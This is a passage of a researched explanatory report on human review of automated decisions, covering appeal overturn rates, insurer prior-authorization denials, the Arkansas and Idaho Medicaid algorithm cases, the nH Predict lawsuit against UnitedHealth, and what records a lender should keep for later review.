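| Wrong refusals the clerk questions | 16 of 20 | 8 of 20 |
| Right refusals the clerk questions | 16 of 80 | 8 of 80 |
| Cases judged correctly | 80 of 100 | 80 of 100 |

Overall accuracy is the same in both orders, so it can hide the advantage of reading the file first. That advantage comes afterwards, when the clerk can look at the system's reasons and re-examine each disagreement. Even if the clerk then settled every disagreement correctly, 12 wrong refusals would remain when the clerk saw the verdict first, compared with 4 when the clerk read the file first. Reading the file first means re-examining 32 disagreements instead of 16.

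Two older experiments support the assumption that order matters. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) had some people decide before seeing an AI system's advice, and made others wait for it or ask for it. These people followed wrong advice less often than people who saw the advice immediately with an explanation, but they least liked the designs that helped them most. Fogliato and colleagues (2022) had 19 veterinary radiologists read X-rays. Those who recorded a provisional opinion first, much like the clerk who reads the file first, agreed with the AI less often, whether it was right or wrong.

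Asking reviewers for an opinion before they see the system's answer isn't enough if they haven't studied the case. Participants in the main experiment by Recchia and colleagues also gave an estimate before they saw GPT-4's answer, but they hadn't yet done any research. On average, their estimates correspond to a probability of about 54 percent for the right answer, barely better than a coin toss, so the participants had little reason to stick to them. Before opening the system's verdict, the clerk should therefore read the file and Marta's evidence, calculate the debt ratio, and write down a provisional decision with the facts it depends on.

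In an appeal, the clerk can usually guess the AI's decision anyway, because people rarely appeal against an approval. Recchia and colleagues warn that expecting a particular answer from a model could bias a reviewer. A bank could reduce this problem by mixing some approved applications in with the appeals and removing the refusal letters. It would have to present Marta's objection as a plain statement that the car loan ended in the spring, with the closing statement attached, and add similar notes to some of the approved files so that a note didn't reveal the outcome.

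Reading everything first is impractical when a file has 300 pages. The system could then point the clerk to the pages that are relevant to each possible decision, without giving its verdict or a score. This still lets the system choose what the clerk sees, so the clerk should also open the documents Marta sent, whether or not the system lists them.

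## What the records of real appeals show

Even a careful clerk can correct only the refusals that people appeal, and in the largest published statistics, most people who are refused never appeal. People also took many of the best-known disputes about automated decisions to courts, regulators and the press instead of through an ordinary appeal.

### Forty-three public disputes

Pi, Lichner and colleagues studied 43 such disputes in *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI* (2026). They searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports about AI failures, for words such as "petition" and "lawsuit", and added cases from the news and two earlier studies. This gave 87 candidates. They kept disputes in which identifiable people made specific demands of an identifiable organisation, and stopped adding cases when new ones revealed nothing more about how such disputes work.

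The cases range from a wrongful arrest after a faulty face match to an open letter calling for a pause in AI experiments, so only some are appeals against a decision about one person. All of them attracted public attention, but Marta's appeal probably wouldn't.

People who had suffered a clear loss usually complained or sued on their own behalf. Public-interest groups supported them, or acted alone when the harm was spread over many people. Unions and professional bodies sometimes objected before any harm had occurred. Regulators also brought challenges, because some could not enforce their own decisions. Several European authorities fined the face-recognition company Clearview AI, for example, but it has largely avoided paying by arguing that they have no jurisdiction over it.

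Pi and colleagues sorted the organisations' responses into six groups. The counts below come from their list of cases, and one case can appear in several rows.

| Response | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Justifying the algorithm | 20 | Arkansas called a tool for allocating home care "much more objective" than human evaluations |
| Avoiding scrutiny | 16 | Idaho claimed that its formula for care budgets was a trade secret |
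| Denying responsibility | 15 | Air Canada argued that its chatbot was a separate legal entity |
| Denying or downplaying harm | 15 | A US eating disorders charity accused a user of inventing complaints about its chatbot |
| Restricting ways to challenge | 9 | Clearview AI argued that an Illinois privacy law didn't apply to a New York company |
| Making small concessions or delaying | 6 | Amazon appealed a French fine for monitoring workers and continued the practice meanwhile |

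These counts are probably too low. The list for Arkansas, for example, leaves out restricting challenges and making small concessions, though the text describes both responses. Still, the most common response was to justify the system, which a language model can do instantly and at any length.

In 16 of the 43 cases, the organisation abandoned the system or plan that people had challenged. The affected people received compensation or got back what they had lost in only seven. The first figure is weak evidence of how often organisations give in, because some of the cases came from research on systems that institutions had discontinued. But together the figures show that an organisation can drop a faulty system without compensating the people it harmed.

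Disputes ended fastest when the harm was obvious, had a clear source and was easy to undo. In 2020, an algorithm lowered nearly 40 percent of A-level grades in the UK, and the government returned to teachers' assessments within days. A case that began in 2023 over alleged discrimination by Workday's hiring software is still unresolved. Workday sells the software to many employers and argued that only the employers were responsible for hiring decisions.

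Pi and colleagues found that publicity and support from other groups helped, but couldn't make up for a lack of enforcement. The most important factor early in a dispute was whether people could trace the harm to someone, and after they won, it was whether anyone could make the organisation carry out the ruling.

### Home care in Arkansas and Idaho

Two of the cases concern Medicaid, the US public health insurance for people with low incomes, which also pays for care at home. In Arkansas, the Department of Human Services used a scoring tool called RUGS to decide how many hours of care each person received. In 2016, nearly half of the recipients had their hours cut sharply.

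The recipients could see that they had lost hours, but the tool's faults emerged only through discovery, the stage of a lawsuit in which each side must hand over relevant documents. The tool had assigned too few hours and ignored some medical conditions. Someone with one of those conditions had a strong argument that the tool had never considered an important fact about them, but they couldn't make it without knowing which conditions the tool counted.

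State officials pointed out that some people had gained hours, and said human evaluators could show favouritism. They also argued that recipients had to complete the state's appeals process before going to court, but the courts rejected that argument. The state made exceptions for individual plaintiffs but resisted an audit or changes to the algorithm for everyone else.

A federal court ruled that the state had violated due process, and a state court invalidated the algorithm in a separate lawsuit. The state replaced it with another tool in 2019. In a 2023 settlement, seven years after the cuts to home care, the state agreed to pay damages and to give detailed explanations when it reduces anyone's care in the future.

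In Idaho, people sued in 2012 over a formula that set their Medicaid budgets. When the state claimed the formula was a trade secret, the plaintiffs argued instead that they had no meaningful opportunity to contest the cuts to their budgets. The argument succeeded, and in a 2017 settlement the state agreed to replace the formula and improve appeal rights. But in March 2025 a court found the state's health department in contempt for its delays and appointed an official to oversee compliance. The state still hadn't fully carried out the settlement in 2026.

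The new argument succeeded because the plaintiffs only had to show that they couldn't check the formula, not prove that it was wrong.

### How to read an overturn rate

Suppose a bank refuses 10,000 applications, applicants appeal 1 percent of the refusals, and 80 percent of those appeals succeed. Of the 100 refusals appealed, the bank has overturned 80 and confirmed 20, and the other 9,900 remain untested.

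The overturn rate is 80 percent, but this doesn't mean that the bank was wrong 80 percent of the time. Even if it decided every appeal correctly, the number of wrong refusals could be anywhere from 80 to 9,980, depending on the untested ones. If *s* is the share of refusals that people appeal and *o* is the overturn rate, the share of wrong refusals lies between

*s*·*o* and 1 − *s*(1 − *o*)

which here means between 0.8 and 99.8 percent.

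The lower figure can still be too high if the reviewer accepts unfounded complaints. An appeal may also succeed because the applicant has added a missing document, so the refusal may have been reasonable at the time. A refusal caused by the bank's mistake about Marta's car loan and one caused by another applicant's forgotten payslip would both count as overturned.

The bank could narrow the range by having independent reviewers decide a random sample of the unappealed refusals from scratch. If they found 30 mistakes in a sample of 200, the estimated error rate would be 15 percent, give or take about 5 points. That would mean roughly 1,000 to 2,000 wrong refusals among the 9,900, so the appeals would have corrected fewer than one mistake in ten.

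A higher overturn rate doesn't necessarily mean that appeals correct more refusals. *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026), by the US health policy research organisation KFF, includes prior authorization figures for traditional Medicare, the government's health insurance mainly for people aged 65 and over. Prior authorization requires a patient or doctor to get approval before treatment. The first two columns of figures below are for 2022, and the last is their product.

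| Type of request | Denials appealed | Appeals that succeeded | Denials overturned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical equipment and supplies | 1.5% | 63.9% | 1.0% |
| Certain hospital outpatient services | 6.6% | 22.2% | 1.5% |
| Non-emergency ambulance transport | 19.6% | 26.3% | 5.2% |

Appeals about equipment succeeded more than twice as often as appeals about ambulances, but they overturned a much smaller share of denials because people appealed equipment denials far less often. Perhaps people appealed those denials only when they had a very strong case. Comparing the two services only by how often appeals succeeded would miss this difference in how often people appealed.

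### Denials by US health insurers

The most complete figures are for Medicare Advantage, in which private insurers provide Medicare coverage. According to KFF, these insurers decided 52.8 million prior authorization requests in 2024 and denied 4.1 million in full or in part. Patients or their doctors appealed 11.5 percent of the denials, and 80.7 percent of those appeals succeeded at least partly.

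That is about 470,000 appeals and 380,000 overturned denials, which leaves more than 3.6 million denials that nobody appealed. If only one in ten of those was wrong, that would be about 360,000 wrong denials, almost as many as were overturned on appeal.

KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026) has newer figures, which the largest insurers had to publish for 2025. They cover non-urgent requests in three markets, including Medicaid managed care (Medicaid coverage through private insurers) and the ACA Marketplace (where people buy their own insurance under the Affordable Care Act).

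| Market | Requests denied | Appealed denials overturned |
|---|---|---|
| Medicare Advantage | 12% | 67% |
| Medicaid managed care | 14% | 47% |
| ACA Marketplace | 18% | 43% |

The Medicare Advantage overturn rates of 80.7 percent one year and 67 percent the next aren't comparable, so they don't show that the rate fell. The first covers all appeals to all the insurers, while the second covers only the six largest. The second also weights insurers by their number of members, so one with many members and few appeals can have a large effect on the average. Kaiser Permanente, for example, overturned 40 percent of its appealed denials in 2025, and people appealed 1.6 percent of its denials in 2024.

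The differences between markets may also reflect the rules for appeals. If a Medicare Advantage insurer upholds its own denial, the case automatically goes to an independent reviewer. A government inspector has suggested that this encourages insurers to check their denials more carefully at the first appeal. If a bank's failed appeals all went to an outside reviewer, the bank might also overturn more refusals without having made more mistakes.

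For 2025, insurers have to publish only percentages, not the number of requests or appeals. An insurer that reports overturning 0 percent may have rejected every appeal or received none. Insurers also don't have to explain why they changed a decision, so readers can't tell from the figures whether the insurer made a mistake or paperwork was missing.

Besides denying prior authorization, insurers can refuse to pay a claim. KFF's *Claims Denials and Appeals in ACA Marketplace Plans in 2024* reports that Marketplace insurers denied 19 percent of claims for services from in-network providers, or about 85 million claims.

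### The lawsuit over nH Predict

None of the required figures show whether AI made or influenced a denial. That question is central to a lawsuit against UnitedHealth, the largest Medicare Advantage insurer, over nH Predict, a tool that projects how long a patient will need care in a nursing facility after leaving hospital. The *Complaint* (2023) alleges that UnitedHealth used the tool to end payment for elderly patients' care too early and in bad faith. UnitedHealth denies using it for coverage decisions and told Healthcare Dive that it bases those decisions on Medicare's criteria and the terms of the patient's plan.

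The plaintiffs say the tool has a 90 percent error rate. The Hospitalist reports that they infer this from the share of denials that were reversed after a medical professional reviewed them, though only 0.2 percent of policyholders appeal. If people appeal 0.2 percent of 100,000 denials and win 90 percent of those appeals, they overturn 180 denials and leave 99,800 untested. A 90 percent reversal rate is a good reason to investigate the tool, but it isn't the tool's error rate.

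The remaining claims are for breach of contract and of the duty of good faith. UnitedHealth's insurance documents said that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would decide claims, so the plaintiffs have to show that it broke that promise. InsuranceNewsNet's *Minnesota judge* cites an investigation by the news site STAT, which reported that managers set staff a goal of keeping patients' stays within 1 percent of the projected days. For a projected stay of 20 days, that is a margin of less than five hours. A physician working towards such a target could sign every decision and still have little freedom to disagree with the tool, so an employee's signature on a denial may not settle whether UnitedHealth kept its promise.

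In March 2026, the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026) set out what UnitedHealth must disclose:

- how nH Predict works, what it was meant to achieve, and whether its purpose was to replace physicians' decisions
- who designed and approved it, and how UnitedHealth's AI review board oversaw it
- policies and training for the nursing-facility claims in dispute, going back to 2017
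- performance evaluations, pay and discipline of the staff who recommend how long care should last
- savings UnitedHealth expected to make on these claims

UnitedHealth doesn't have to hand over the tool's data, rules or source code, or the medical guidelines behind it, because the court was not persuaded that they were relevant to a breach of contract. The plaintiffs may learn what the tool was for and how staff used it, but they can't rerun it on a patient's corrected file, which would often give more useful evidence for an individual appeal.

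The court also explained that it wanted records from before UnitedHealth began using the tool in 2019 because a Senate report had found that the company's denial rate for post-hospital care more than doubled after that. Comparing denial rates before and after can show that something changed when the company adopted the tool, which overturn rates can't, but it doesn't show which denials were wrong.

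The case is still far from a verdict. *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (Elkins, 2026) gave the plaintiffs until December 31, 2026 to ask for permission to sue on behalf of all affected members, and set a trial-ready date of about December 6, 2027. Those dates may change, because in September the judge extended one deadline and told the parties to propose changes to the others (U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota, *Minute Entry*, 2026).

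The *Plaintiffs’ Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants’ Motion* (2026) proposes one measure of damages based on the extra amount that members paid for insurance because they expected the promised review. If the court accepts this measure, the plaintiffs may not have to prove which individual denials were wrong. As in Idaho, they would be objecting mainly to how the organisation made its decisions.

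### Counting AI decisions separately

Maryland has begun to collect some of the missing information. Since October 2025, health insurers reporting their denials to the state must state whether they used AI, an algorithm or other software to make them, according to the Maryland Insurance Administration's *Updates to Carrier Reporting Form for Adverse Decisions and Grievances*.

A yes-or-no answer doesn't show how much the software influenced a denial. Kwei's *Use of AI for Utilization Review Denials* explains that in Maryland only a physician, or a panel that includes one, may deny care as medically unnecessary, and that AI may not deny, delay or modify care. Every lawful denial there is therefore officially a human decision. An insurer could truthfully answer "yes" whether the software only sorted the documents or recommended the denial to a physician who accepted every recommendation. It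 would help to know how often physicians disagreed with the software, and how often people won their appeals when the physician had agreed with it.

### Content moderation in the European Union

The EU's Digital Services Act normally requires a platform that removes a post to tell the user whether it used automated means to find the post or make the decision. The user can complain to the platform or take the dispute to a certified out-of-court body, whose decisions aren't binding. Platforms must publish how many complaints they receive and how many decisions they reverse, and the certified bodies must report their results to national regulators.

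The overturn rates of platforms and outside bodies measure different things. Suppose a platform receives 1,000 complaints and reverses 300 of its decisions. Ten of the 700 unsuccessful users go to an outside body, which sides with six of them. The platform's overturn rate is 30 percent and the outside body's is 60 percent, but the outside body reviewed only ten of the 700 decisions the platform upheld, and those ten users may have had the strongest cases.

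To show whether automated removals are less reliable than human ones, a platform would have to report the number of removals, complaints and reversals separately for each. Even then, a lower reversal rate for automated removals might only mean that they include more obvious spam, or that fewer of the affected users complained.

### Language models at the appeal stage

nH Predict makes projections and doesn't write arguments, and the Arkansas tool only assigned hours of care. Language models could do much more of the work in an appeal. Kath, Badhe and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline*, a survey of how platforms could use such models against online abuse, describes two tasks for them at this stage. A model can summarise long evidence for a human moderator, such as a video transcript or comment thread, and it can draft an explanation of the decision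 based on the platform's policy.

Kath and colleagues present these tasks as part of a framework that draws on research and industry practice, so their description isn't evidence that any particular platform already handles appeals this way. They expect the drafts to make enforcement more consistent and more transparent to users. But a draft that starts from the policy and the existing decision justifies that decision and may not address the user's objection. Such drafts could also make it much easier to justify the algorithm, which was the most common response in the 43 disputes.

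In the university programming course, language models reviewed students' appeals against grades that models had given. Having two AI systems debate an appeal is still only a proposal.

Medicare has been testing AI and similar technology for prior authorization in six states since January 2026, but for first decisions, not appeals. People who receive denials can use AI too. Pi and colleagues cite a January 2025 Guardian report on a tool that helps people counter health insurers' automated denials. If such tools make appealing easier, more people will appeal, and the overturn rate may fall simply because the appeals include weaker cases.

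### What to record for a later review

Reviewers can examine only what an organisation has kept. UnitedHealth missed the original deadline for handing over its documents. According to InsuranceNewsNet's *Judge gives UnitedHealth until April 29 to hand over AI claim denial*, its lawyers blamed the volume of data and the difficulty of collecting records going back nearly nine years. An organisation that saves a complete record of each decision at the time would have much less to search for.

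For a decision like Marta's, the bank's log should contain:

- the exact data the system used, with the source and date of each item, including the entry for the car loan
- the version of the model and of the lending policy, and the threshold that applied
- for a language model, the full text it received, including instructions, earlier messages and any past cases
- the system's original output, with any score, and the letter the bank sent
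- the name and role of anyone who reviewed the decision, which documents they opened, and what they concluded before and after seeing the system's output
- any targets or instructions that limited the reviewer's freedom to disagree
- the appeal itself, every new document, any summary the system wrote for the reviewer, and the reason for the final decision

The log has to include the original output because running a language model again may not reproduce it. In the audit of past cases, one model approved the same refund request in three of six runs. If Marta's bank kept only her file and the model's name, a second run might approve her even though nobody had corrected anything, and the reviewer couldn't tell why the first run had refused her.

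A log this detailed contains sensitive information, so the bank should limit who can read it and delete it once the time for appeals and lawsuits has passed. The bank also needs to protect the log from later changes. Otherwise, an employee could replace the 1,500 euros with the corrected figure, making the original refusal look inexplicable, or add a reason that nobody had considered at the time.

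The bank should record the reason for each final decision specifically enough to count how often each reason occurs. It could use separate categories for a mistake in its own records, a document the applicant hadn't sent before, a misread policy, and an exception to the policy. Marta's approval would go in the first category, with a note that the credit record still listed a paid-off loan. If several successful appeals had the same note, the bank could search its unappealed refusals for the same error and correct them without waiting for those applicants to complain.
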